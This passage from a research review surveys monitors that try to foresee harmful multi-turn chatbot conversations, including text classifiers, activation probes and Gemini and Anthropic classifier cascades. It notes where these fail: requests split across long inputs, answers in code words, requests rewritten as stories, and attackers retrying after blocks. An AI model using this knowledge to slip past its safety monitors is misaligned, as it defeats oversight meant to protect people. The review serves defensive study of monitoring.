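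Over the whole Reddit test set, the waiting rule cut the false alarm rate from 34.3% to 26.7% per conversation, while accuracy stayed at 70.9%. The average warning time barely changed, from 3.9 comments to 3.8, but the system caught 68.4% of attacks instead of 76.1%. In 1,000 conversations, half of which derail, this means about 38 fewer false alarms and 38 more missed attacks. The trade-off is better where derailment is rare. If only 5% of those conversations derailed, the system would raise about 72 fewer false alarms and miss about four more attacks.

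A stricter threshold also reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, so the waiting rule should be compared with a threshold that gives the same false alarm rate. Kim and colleagues picked such a threshold using the test data, an advantage no real system would have, and it caught 66.8% of attacks. The waiting rule caught 1.6 percentage points more, and most of its drop in false alarms could have come from a stricter threshold. Waiting did better at every setting they tried on the Reddit data, but a stricter threshold did slightly better on the Wikipedia data. They expected little benefit there because that set leaves out conversations with rude comments before the end and so contains few recoveries.

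The simulated replies still seem to belong in the separate decision. When Kim and colleagues used them only to improve the estimate, accuracy fell slightly, to 70.2% with averaging and 70.0% with majority voting. Their rule uses replies simulated just one comment ahead and can only delay an alarm. They suggest that a future version could also raise an alarm earlier when the simulated replies escalate.

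### What moderators wanted

In *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022), Schluger, Chang and colleagues interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators and let them try a prototype based on CRAFT. The prototype ranked live discussions by estimated risk and used arrows to show how much the latest comment had changed each estimate. Clicking on a discussion showed the estimate after every comment.

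The administrators liked the idea of watching risky discussions, but there were too many to follow. One counted 60 to 65 that were always at risk. Five of the nine thought the ranking and the arrows would help them choose. Three also wanted to know a discussion's age, since one that has been silent for days is probably over. Another three asked for a summary of the latest part of a discussion, because quarrels often stray far from the original topic.

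Several administrators also wanted to know the reasons behind a forecast, ideally including which comment might set off an attack. They were thinking of editors who politely press their point until someone else loses patience. Forecasting only the outburst would direct attention to the person who lost patience. Schluger and colleagues nevertheless advise against using current forecasting models to assign blame.

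One administrator would trust a tool that highlighted a heated discussion, but not one that decided whom to block. Another now rarely intervened early, because editors assume that an administrator who joins an argument is about to punish someone. Even a correct warning can do harm if it leads to the wrong response. The nine administrators had recommended one another for the study, so their views may not be typical.

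Warnings can also go to the people who are arguing. In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) gave ChangeMyView users a browser extension that showed them the risk as they drafted a reply. In a two-month randomised experiment, users spent 9% longer on their drafts when they saw a warning, and their edits tended to lower the risk, whereas edits made without warnings tended to raise it. Chang and colleagues describe the effects as small. Kim and colleagues report that 62% of users said false alarms were a common problem.

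### What carries over to conversations with an AI

Researchers have applied the method to other discussions between people. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025), for example, uses it on GitHub, where programmers work on shared software, and bases its forecasts on a language model's summaries of how each discussion has developed. Applying the method to conversations with an AI is a bigger step. None of these experiments tested it on chatbots, so what follows is inferred from the human results.

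The procedure should carry over well. A monitor for AI conversations also has to update its score without knowing when the conversation will end, and it can keep the estimate separate from the decision to alert. Matched pairs would be useful too. If the harmful training conversations are about bank notices, some of the harmless ones should be as well, or the monitor may flag bank employees who are writing ordinary notices.

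The verbal cues are less likely to carry over to AI conversations. Thanks and hedges were good signs on Wikipedia, but the user in the pensioner example can be polite throughout, and in a delusional loop the warmth is part of the problem. A calm next message is also weaker evidence. It may show that an angry person has cooled down, but it is little evidence that a fraudster has given up. Waiting for it can also be riskier, because the model's next reply may be the compliance point.

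The biggest difference between a forum and a chatbot is that a chatbot's operator can change one of the two parties. A Wikipedia administrator can join a discussion and hope that people listen, but the operator can give the model new instructions or replace it. The operator can also sample possible replies from the model in the conversation, so only the user's side has to be simulated. If nine of ten possible replies would calm a forum discussion, the rule from Kim and colleagues is to wait and see what the person writes, whereas a chatbot's operator can send one of the nine.

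This control also helps in judging alarms. When an alarm leads to a successful intervention, no harm follows, so the record looks the same as after a false alarm. Moderators cannot rerun a quarrel to check whether the alarm was correct, but an operator can restart the model from the same turn with a simulated user and no intervention. The result will depend on how realistically the simulated user behaves.

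## Can a classifier that reads the text see trouble coming?

A text classifier is the easiest runtime monitor to add to a chatbot, since it needs only the transcript and works with any model. Its developers have to choose how much of the conversation it reads, what it predicts, and how to label the turns it learns from. Of these choices, labelling probably has the most influence on whether its early warnings are reliable in real use.

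### How much to read

The classifier that takes the least compute reads only the latest message, and sometimes that is nearly enough. *HRGuard* (2026) tests a filter against relationship manipulation. Scores for the current turn alone triggered the filter about as often as scores that accumulated over the conversation, and most interventions came at turn 2. This fits the finding from forum arguments that the latest comment contains most of the evidence.

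Requests spread over many turns are harder to catch this way. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, describe RECAST, a classifier that reads every finished turn. In a conversation about car theft, it scored the risk at 0.85 after turn 5. When the researchers deleted turn 3, that score fell to 0.004. They chose this conversation as a case study, but the pattern held more widely. Without the component that retrieves older context, RECAST warned of fewer harmful conversations (80.8% instead of 88.3%) and flagged more harmless ones (18.3% instead of 12.3%).

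A classifier can also read the model's replies, including the draft the model is about to send. Shen and colleagues built their monitor, TurnGate, around that draft.

### TurnGate and the closure turn

TurnGate tries to block at the turn where sending the draft would complete what the user needs to do harm, which Shen and colleagues call the closure turn:

t* = the first turn t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1

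Here xₜ is the conversation up to turn t, including the draft, and g is the harmful goal. Suff equals 1 if a capable person could achieve g with the information in xₜ, and 0 otherwise. Suff depends on all of xₜ taken together, whereas a judge who reads replies one at a time assesses each separately.

To get labelled examples, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker question commercial models in pursuit of harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity. The attacker followed up on useful answers and tried another line of questions after a refusal, so each goal produced many branching conversations. After every turn, a judge model with access to the goal checked whether the answers so far gave enough information to achieve it, and the conversation ended at the first turn where they did. Another model then rechecked that turn and confirmed that the information had still been insufficient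 one turn earlier.

The harmless conversations use similar technical vocabulary for innocent purposes. In one, a sociological discussion of drug trafficking, three other monitors each raised a false alarm at a different turn. There were 400 harmful and 400 harmless starting questions, with 20 conversations per question, or 8,000 conversations of each kind.

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the correct decision, pass or block, at every turn. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded it for letting replies through before closure and for blocking at closure. It was penalized for missing the closure turn and for blocking harmless conversations. It was also penalized for blocking early, but the penalty shrank as the block got closer to closure.

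The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on conversations from starting questions that it had not seen in training.

| Monitor | Harmless: never blocked | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at closure | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 37.9% |
| Same base model, one label per conversation | 60.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 8.9% |
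| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 64.8% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, history and draft reply | 82.6% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, history and draft reply | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of harmful conversations in time and raised false alarms in 16.6% of harmless ones. The false alarm rate should be lower in ordinary use, because the harmless conversations in this test were designed to look suspicious. Llama Guard, a standard safety filter designed for single messages, missed almost all the harmful conversations even when given the full history.

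The model in the third row was trained only on labels for whole conversations, not individual turns. It blocked most of the harmful conversations before closure, but also 39.1% of the harmless ones. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard had a similar problem when they labeled the early parts of forum arguments with the final outcome.

It is unclear from these results how much the draft reply helps. GPT-5.2 missed far more harmful conversations with the draft than without it, but the instructions also differed: one version was told to judge the intention behind the user's messages, and the other to judge whether the latest exchange contained harmful content. All the monitors that Shen and colleagues trained read the draft, so there is no trained version without it for comparison. Reading the draft also means the application cannot show users a reply word by word as the model writes it, because TurnGate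 has to check the whole draft first.

Shen and colleagues count early blocks as errors, but these blocks are the most interesting result for early warning. On their scale, a block at turn 2 of a conversation that closes at turn 4 scores 2/4, or 0.5. The published scores imply that early blocks averaged 0.46, or a little under halfway to closure. The first half of these conversations therefore seems to contain some evidence of the attacker's purpose.

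That evidence may partly consist of the automated attacker's habits. When Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity, it missed 50.3% of harmful conversations, compared with 20.8% when they trained it on cybersecurity. When tested on chemistry, it missed 41.2% after training on cybersecurity, compared with 11.8% after training on chemistry. TurnGate also did worse against a live attacker that could back up and try again after each block. The attacker succeeded in 26% of cases with one round of five attempts, and in nearly 68% with five rounds.

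### Predicting how many turns remain

RECAST estimates how soon harm will come, while TurnGate decides whether to stop the current reply. After each turn, RECAST gives separate probabilities that the first harmful reply will come in one, two or three turns, and a fourth that it will come later or never. It raises an alarm when the first three add up to more than a threshold. After turn 5 of the car-theft conversation, those three were about 0.02, 0.41 and 0.42, for a total of 0.85. The harmful reply came two turns later, at turn 7.

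In its test conversations, RECAST flagged 88.3% of harmful cases before the first harmful reply, with an average lead of 2.41 turns. Its false alarm rate was 12.3% per conversation. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut false alarms from 18.6% to 9.8% but also shortened the lead from 3.32 turns to 2.07.

RECAST did much worse against live attacks. Lin and colleagues ended each conversation at the first alarm, and the share of successful attacks fell only from 71.5% to 45.9%. For the two attack methods in RECAST's training data, the share fell from 62.2% to 36.6%. If RECAST had warned in time in 88% of those attacks, only about 7% would have succeeded. The test conversations were probably easier than live attacks, perhaps because Lin and colleagues had lengthened and rewritten them in the same way as the training data.

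### Monitors that reason over the history

Other monitors write out their reasoning about the conversation before they reach a verdict. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, had people label every turn of 2,177 attack conversations by whether it showed an intent to attack, which of 37 categories of harm it belonged to, and how severe it was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning to match each label, and the researchers trained a small model to produce such reasoning itself. When the resulting monitor, STREAM, detects a risk, it adds a warning to the user's message instead of blocking it, and leaves the decision to the main model.

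*THRD* does without training. Its system prompts an existing model to rate the latest message from 1 to 5, to judge whether the history shows malicious intent, and to judge whether the last reply could help someone do harm. It then combines the answers:

risk = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

R is the rating of the latest message, and H combines the judgements about the history and the last reply. H counts in full when the latest message looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all when it is plainly dangerous (R = 5), because such a message is reason enough to refuse. The system adds a penalty if the risk has not fallen over three turns. Removing the judgement of the history raised the success rate of one attack method from 1.6% to 26.1%. Shuffling the earlier turns made much less difference, which suggests that their content matters more than their order.

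*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains the chatbot itself to reason before each reply. The chatbot lists signs of manipulation, such as a claim of authority or a steady narrowing towards harmful detail. It then rates, from 1 to 10, how plausible an innocent reading of the conversation is and, separately, how plausible a malicious one is. A conversation rated 8 for innocent and 5 for malicious is ambiguous, while one rated 1 for innocent and 5 for malicious has no good innocent explanation. A single score for malice would treat them alike, because both score 5. The chatbot then answers normally, answers without operational detail, or declines.

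| Monitor | Attack success, before and after | Measured effect on harmless requests | Extra work per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, from Kuo and colleagues, with GPT-4.1 | 83.3% to 40.7% | Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 91.3% to 87.2% | One run of a model with 1.5 billion parameters |
| *THRD*, with Llama 3 8B and one attack method | 86.7% to 1.6% | Refusals rose from 16.0% to 18.8% | About 22 seconds on one consumer graphics card |
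| TRACE, from Miah and colleagues, with Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9% to 14.5% | Full answers stayed level, at 93.0% and 93.3% | About 250 tokens of reasoning in harmless chats and 520 under attack |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the attacks, models and judges differ. STREAM's average also combines very different results for different attack methods. It cut the success rate of one from 88% to 18%, but another still succeeded 90% of the time. When Lin and colleagues tested the system from *THRD*, one attack method succeeded 45.9% of the time, compared with 1.6% in the original tests on Llama 3 8B. They used different harmful requests and were comparing the system with their own, so the true rate may be between the two figures. The gap is still large enough that a monitor's published results need independent testing before anyone relies on them.

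The refusal figures also don't measure how often a long harmless conversation triggers a false alarm, because *THRD* and Miah and colleagues tested refusals on single prompts, which have no history. This matters most for *THRD*, whose system refuses every later message once it has refused one. Removing that rule raised attack success from 1.6% to 5.2%, a modest increase in exchange for letting people continue after a false alarm.

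In most attacks, these monitors detect little at turn 1 but soon detect much more. The system from *THRD* first refused at turn 1 in 18% to 29% of attacks, depending on the model, and at turn 2 in 56% to 62%. TRACE found signs of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. Part of that rise may be a selection effect, since an attack is more likely to reach turn 7 if earlier attempts failed.

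### The shape of a conversation

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, ask whether a monitor can use only how a conversation moves and ignore what the messages mean. They convert each message into an embedding and treat the sequence as a path through space. They measure the path's total length, the distance between its ends, how directly it runs, and patterns such as the longest run of steps in which one of the numbers keeps falling. A simple classifier uses these measurements to predict whether an attack will succeed.

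On 7,525 simulated attacks, the AUROC was 0.991, but nearly all of this came from a confound, conversation length. Successful attacks ended as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks ran to the eight-turn limit. The classifier therefore only had to tell short conversations from long ones. Removing the number of turns from the data changed nothing, because path length increases with the number of turns and served as a substitute. A live monitor cannot use conversation length this way, since at turn 3 every conversation is three turns long, whether or not it will end there.

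To remove the confound, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the first six turns of every conversation that had at least six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They estimate how much of the original result came from length with a standard formula:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here d is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, and Φ converts it into a probability. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a d of 3.35, and 0.70 to a d of 0.74. If length and shape are independent and normally distributed, their squared distances add up to the total squared distance, so shape accounts for 0.74²/3.35², or about 5% of it, and length for the other 95%.

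Some of the remaining signal could have come from the harmful reply, if the attack succeeded at turn 6. But removing turn 6 lowered the AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.67, and the first two turns alone gave 0.61. Llama Guard performed at chance (0.49) on the first four turns. The shape of the path therefore contains a weak early signal that a content filter misses.

The classifier is too weak to act on alone. At its default setting, only about 30% of the attacks it flagged went on to succeed, compared with 22% of all attacks in the set. The six-turn limit also excluded every attack that succeeded sooner, or about seven out of eight successful attacks, going by the published totals. Every conversation in the study was an attack by the same method, so the classifier learned to tell successful attacks from failed ones rather than attackers from harmless users.

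### When a student and an attacker write the same thing

Suppose a student of network security and an attacker send a chatbot the same five messages and get the same replies. Any classifier that reads only the text, however large it is or however well it reasons, has to give both conversations the same score, so at any threshold it flags both or neither.

Openings are rarely identical word for word, so what matters is how much more likely an attacker is to write a given opening than a student. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

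odds of an attacker after the opening = odds before × P(opening if attacker) / P(opening if student)

If there is one attacker for every 1,000 students and both are equally likely to write the opening, the odds that its writer is an attacker stay at 1 to 1,000. If attackers are 20 times as likely to write it, the odds rise to 1 to 50. That is a strong clue by the standards of this field, but a monitor that blocked every conversation with this opening would still block 50 students for each attacker.

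In the pensioner example, the first real clue comes at turn 4 and the compliance point is turn 7, so a text monitor can reliably give at most three turns of warning. Any alarm before turn 4 would also flag a bank employee who had written the same messages.

RECAST gave sensible scores in a similar test. Lin and colleagues paired the car-theft conversation with one about preventing theft, and the first four turns of both covered much the same ground. RECAST scored both at 0.11 or less in those turns. After turn 5, the harmful conversation's score rose to 0.85, while the other's stayed close to zero. Across all their pairs, the average gap between the harmful and harmless conversations' risk scores grew from 0.15 at the earliest point measured to 0.69 shortly before the harm.

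A classifier can identify from early text what information the user already has and what the next reply would add. Neither depends on who is asking, so TurnGate's closure turn is a sensible target. Refusing everybody at that turn is reasonable for the most dangerous information, but it works less well for the bank notice, because an honest employee needs much the same text as the fraudster. The classifier cannot identify a purpose that the user has kept out of the conversation. The chatbot can ask about it, and an evasive or implausible answer would be new evidence, but a careful attacker will have a good answer ready.

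### Labels that know the ending

A classifier trained on final outcomes can estimate risk accurately if its training data contains students and attackers in realistic proportions. It would then give their shared opening a score of about 0.001. But harmful conversations often make up half of a training set, and then the same opening gets a score of about 0.5.

The bigger problem is that a label can depend on hindsight, meaning information that was not in the text at the time. Kuo and colleagues told their raters the attacker's objective before showing them the conversation. A rater who knows that the user wants to defraud pensioners will probably see the question about how banks word their notices as an attack. A classifier trained on such labels learns either to treat ordinary questions as attacks or to recognise the style of the simulated attackers.

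Hindsight can also enter through the harmless examples. To make a harmless twin for each harmful conversation, Lin and colleagues had one model find the earlier turns that contributed to the harm and another rewrite them towards a safe purpose. This rewriting made the twins differ before the harm occurs. Real students and attackers may not diverge so early, which could be another reason RECAST did worse against live attacks.

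TurnGate's labels avoid the worst of this problem. The judge had access to the user's goal, but the correct decision in a harmful conversation is still "pass" until the closure turn, so innocent opening turns aren't labeled harmful. The labels for harmless conversations are more of a problem, because Shen and colleagues define these conversations as having no closure turn on the grounds that the simulated user had no harmful goal. If the user in a harmless conversation happened to collect the same dangerous information as the user in a harmful one, the two conversations would have opposite labels with nothing in the text to explain the difference.

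For TRACE, Miah and colleagues cut each conversation into pieces that end at successive user messages and had a model label each piece separately. Later turns therefore can't influence a label, but the labels measure how suspicious a conversation looks to the labelling model, which may be wrong about how the conversation will end.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks, recommends reporting how much of the conversation a monitor observes and the earliest point at which the harmful objective can be identified. Human raters could locate that point by reading each conversation one turn at a time without knowing the goal. An alarm well before that point would be suspect even if the conversation ended in harm, because the monitor may have responded to a quirk of the simulated attacker that real attackers do not share.

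## What do activation probes add?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of the conversation's text. The model computes those activations from the text, so if a student and an attacker have identical conversations with it, a probe gives both the same score, just as a text classifier would.

Probes have two well-supported advantages. They require very little extra computation, because they reuse activations the model has already produced, and they tend to make different mistakes from text classifiers, so it helps to use both. Activations may also contain information about what the model is about to write, which is more interesting for early warning, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

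### Building a probe

Developers start with conversations that they have labelled, for example as harmful or harmless. They run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle of the network. For every token, this gives a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, x. The probe has one weight for each of these numbers, w, and a constant, b. Its score is the dot product of the weights and the activations plus the constant, and a standard function turns the score into a probability:

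z = w · x + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Suppose x has three numbers instead of thousands, with x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5. The dot product is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Adding b gives z = 1, so the probability is 0.73.

A simpler method is to subtract the average activation of the harmless examples from that of the harmful ones and use the difference as the weights. Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis in much the same way. A small amount of data can be enough. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in each of 12 models, using 100 labelled examples of each kind.

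Probes need very little computation compared with language models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

### From token scores to one decision

A probe scores every token, but the operator needs one score for the whole input. How the probe combines the token scores matters little for a short message but a great deal for a long one.

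Suppose ordinary tokens score −1, a harmful request is ten consecutive tokens that each score 3, and a combined score above 0 triggers an alarm. A short attack contains the request and ten ordinary tokens. A long attack contains the same request and 990 ordinary tokens. A long harmless input has 999 ordinary tokens and one misleading word that scores 5, such as "exploit" in a code comment.

| Rule | How it combines the token scores | Short attack | Long attack | Long harmless input |
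|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all tokens | 1.0 | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| Attention | Averages all tokens, but suspicious ones count 20 times as much | 2.8 | −0.33 | −0.88 |
| Exponential moving average | Averages each new score with the running score, then takes the highest value reached | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Maximum | Takes the highest single token | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Averages every run of ten tokens, then takes the highest average | 3.0 | 3.0 | −0.4 |

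The mean misses the long attack because the ordinary tokens outweigh the request. Attention, whose weights a real probe learns from data, reduces this effect but does not remove it. The maximum and the moving average catch both attacks but also raise an alarm over a single word. Only the rolling means classify all three inputs correctly.

They do so because the request fills a whole window. If the ten suspicious tokens were spread out, with nine ordinary ones between each pair, every window would average −0.6 and the rule would miss them. This matters for drift because the evidence may be one slightly odd sentence per turn.

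The best way to combine a probe's scores across tokens depends on what the probe is meant to detect. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage. Attention and the mean did well and rolling means did worse, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

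Experts also use alarming words repeatedly in innocent work. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) addresses this by averaging the eight highest-scoring windows during training, so that one striking phrase is no longer enough to trigger the probe. The resulting probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

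### The Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed account of probes in a commercial product. It describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask about the same weaknesses in the same software.

Gemini accepts inputs of around a million tokens, but training a probe on such inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained most of their probes on shorter material and tested whether they also worked on long inputs. These averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. In the long inputs that were attacks, the harmful request came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code.

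| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Trained with attention, used with the maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Rolling means with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
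| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Long inputs showed the same pattern as the invented example. The mean and attention probes missed nearly all the attacks, while the maximum and moving-average probes raised many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues selected the probe that takes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest one. It did about as well on long inputs as the probe trained on them.

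Multi-turn conversations remained a problem. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks, and the probes that missed few attacks flagged most of the harmless conversations. The false alarm rates are imprecise because the test set appears to have had only 61 harmless conversations, judging by the published percentages. A rate of 11.5% would then mean seven false alarms.

These figures also measure how well the monitors recognize an attack after seeing all of it, not how early they can detect one. The attacks began with innocent or ambiguous questions and ended with openly malicious ones, and the monitors scored the whole input. Kramár and colleagues monitored only the model's input and did not study whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through a reply.

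The selected probe works best in a cascade, where it handles the clear cases and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs more to run. The operator sets two thresholds for the probe's score. An input below the lower threshold is allowed through, one above the upper threshold counts as an attack, and Flash judges those in between. When Flash judged about 8% of inputs, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. The weighting counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

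Google has since applied what it learned to probes for its public Gemini products, but attackers who adapt can still get through. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Judging the exchange

Anthropic's classifiers also read the model's replies and can stop them midway. The classifiers guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which had two text classifiers. One read the user's input. The other read only the reply and predicted after every token whether the complete reply would be harmful. The system refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased compute use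 by 23.7%.

Screening inputs and outputs separately turned out to be a weakness. An attacker could scatter the parts of a request through a long harmless text, where the input classifier missed them. The attacker could also have the model answer in code words. Such a reply looks harmless unless the classifier is also given the part of the conversation that defined the words. Shen and colleagues argue that user messages alone are not enough, and in this case the reply alone is not enough either.

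Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the conversation before it. They later put a probe in front of it. The probe reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes, and passes suspicious exchanges to a text classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares these systems with a rebuilt version of the earlier system. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

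| System | Computing cost, compared with the rebuilt system | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Refusals on ordinary traffic, per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and reply classifiers, rebuilt | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

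The probe's clearest contribution is reducing computation. The security figures rest on very few cases, since the testers found thirteen serious weaknesses in the first system, two in the second, five in the third and one in the last. Most of the drop in refusals must have come from something other than the exchange classifier and the probe. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but the rebuilt version of the old design already had a rate of only 0.073%.

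The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. During that month, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier. The refusal rate is per query, so if refusals were independent, about 1% of twenty-turn conversations would contain at least one. Some of the queries the system would have refused may have been harmful, so the false alarm rate could be lower than 0.05%.

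The combination works partly because probes and text classifiers make different errors. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, running both still misses 10% when they miss the same attacks, but only 1% when their errors are independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on attack attempts agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a text classifier's also let fewer attacks through than averaging the scores of two text classifiers. But a cascade cannot catch an attack that the probe scores as harmless, because the text classifier is never run on it.

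When a probe is trained to score every token, each token is labelled according to the whole conversation, including its ending. If harmful and harmless conversations share an opening, these labels push the probe's estimated probability of harm for that opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the error at each token by e^z, where z is the probe's score averaged over the 16 tokens ending there. A token with a score of −3 then counts about 400 times less than one with a score of 3, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with little penalty.

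This way of training a probe makes sense for a system that stops replies, but it discourages early warning. It heavily penalizes a confident alarm in a harmless conversation but doesn't penalize a low score at the start of a harmful one. The probe will therefore tend to react once harm is visible rather than when the conversation first turns towards it.

### A first filter with little training data

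A less demanding use for a probe is to flag when a conversation deserves a closer look. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high stakes, whether or not the user means harm. In the conversation that began with a cover letter, such a probe might flag the moment when the user asks the ancient spirit about medication, even though the question is innocent.

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on artificial examples written by GPT-4o and tested it on six other data sets, including medical conversations and messages about mental health. Its average AUROC was above 0.91. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, it caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested. They conclude that the probe is too weak to act on alone but useful as a filter, where a false alarm only requires some extra computation.

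Single words caused some of the probe's errors. It rated a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its accuracy considerably.

Operators have few real examples of harmful drift but many harmless conversations. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested how to train a probe in that situation. With one to ten positive examples, using hundreds or thousands of negative ones raised the AUROC by about 0.05 compared with using equal numbers of each. Doubling the number of positive examples with new ones written by a language model also helped, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probe worse, apparently because it learned the style of the artificial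 examples.

The tasks were detecting spam emails and dishonest answers. Harmful drift is much more varied, so a handful of examples may not represent it. If an operator's only examples came from users who find messages in numbers, a probe might learn to recognise talk about numbers rather than drift.

### Flagging harm before it appears on screen

*AERIC* (2026) describes a probe that is meant to look ahead. It monitors a reply as the model writes it and tries to raise an alarm before the harmful part begins. Its target is harm without obviously harmful words, such as bad medical advice in a kind tone. It combines three scores at every token:

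score = hazard − α × support + β × deviation

The hazard score estimates whether a harmful passage will begin within the next few tokens. It is trained on texts labeled with where the harm starts, and a token counts as positive only if that point is close. The support score estimates whether the reply is safe, helpful or calming. The deviation score compares the current activations with those for the user's prompt, and is trained on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. The constants α and β weight the support and deviation scores.

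Suppose both constants are 1 and a gentle reply to a distressed user scores 2.0 for hazard, 2.5 for support and 0.1 for deviation. The total is −0.4. Without the support score it would be 2.1, and the emotional language might trigger a false alarm. The monitor smooths the total over recent tokens and raises an alarm when the result reaches a threshold.

The monitor, using activations from Qwen3-8B, had an AUROC of 0.71 on unsafe dialogue and 0.86 on harmful advice. A text-based guard that also works during the reply scored 0.68 and 0.82. The monitor's success on harmful advice depended mostly on the support score, since the hazard score alone reached only 0.69. These figures use the score at the end of each reply, so they do not show that the monitor can predict harm before it appears.

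A second test measured how early the alarms came. The threshold allowed alarms on at most 10% of the safe examples in a separate data set. The models then answered harmful requests from two standard collections, with each answer limited to 64 tokens.

| Harmful requests | Model | Alarm within 8 tokens | Alarm within 64 tokens | Average tokens withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 64.4% | 32.5 |
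| HarmBench | Gemma 4 E4B | 34.4% | 46.6% | 23.5 |
| SocialHarmBench | Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 32.8 |
| SocialHarmBench | Gemma 4 E4B | 67.6% | 73.6% | 41.9 |

Between 74% and 93% of the alarms came within the first eight tokens of the reply, so the monitor was probably reacting mostly to the request. These requests were openly harmful, and an alarm counted as a success even if the model would have refused.

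The text-based guards raised far fewer alarms in this test, but they used their standard thresholds, which may also produce fewer false alarms. A false alarm rate of 10% per reply would be far too high for long conversations, because about 88% of harmless twenty-turn conversations would trigger at least one alarm if errors were independent.

The monitor itself adds 2.3% to the time a reply takes, compared with 79% for the text-based guard. However, it can detect a problem only some tokens ahead within a reply, not turns ahead. In the pensioner conversation, it could at best stop the forty messages as the model began to write them at turn 7, which is a detection lead of zero. *AERIC* does not specify what the system should do after an alarm.

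*NeuroFilter* (2026) proposes giving a probe the change in activations from one turn to the next, which it calls "activation velocity". A conversation might move steadily in a suspicious direction even if every prompt looks harmless. But activations also change when someone changes the subject, so the probe would have to learn which changes indicate drift.

### Other models and real conversations

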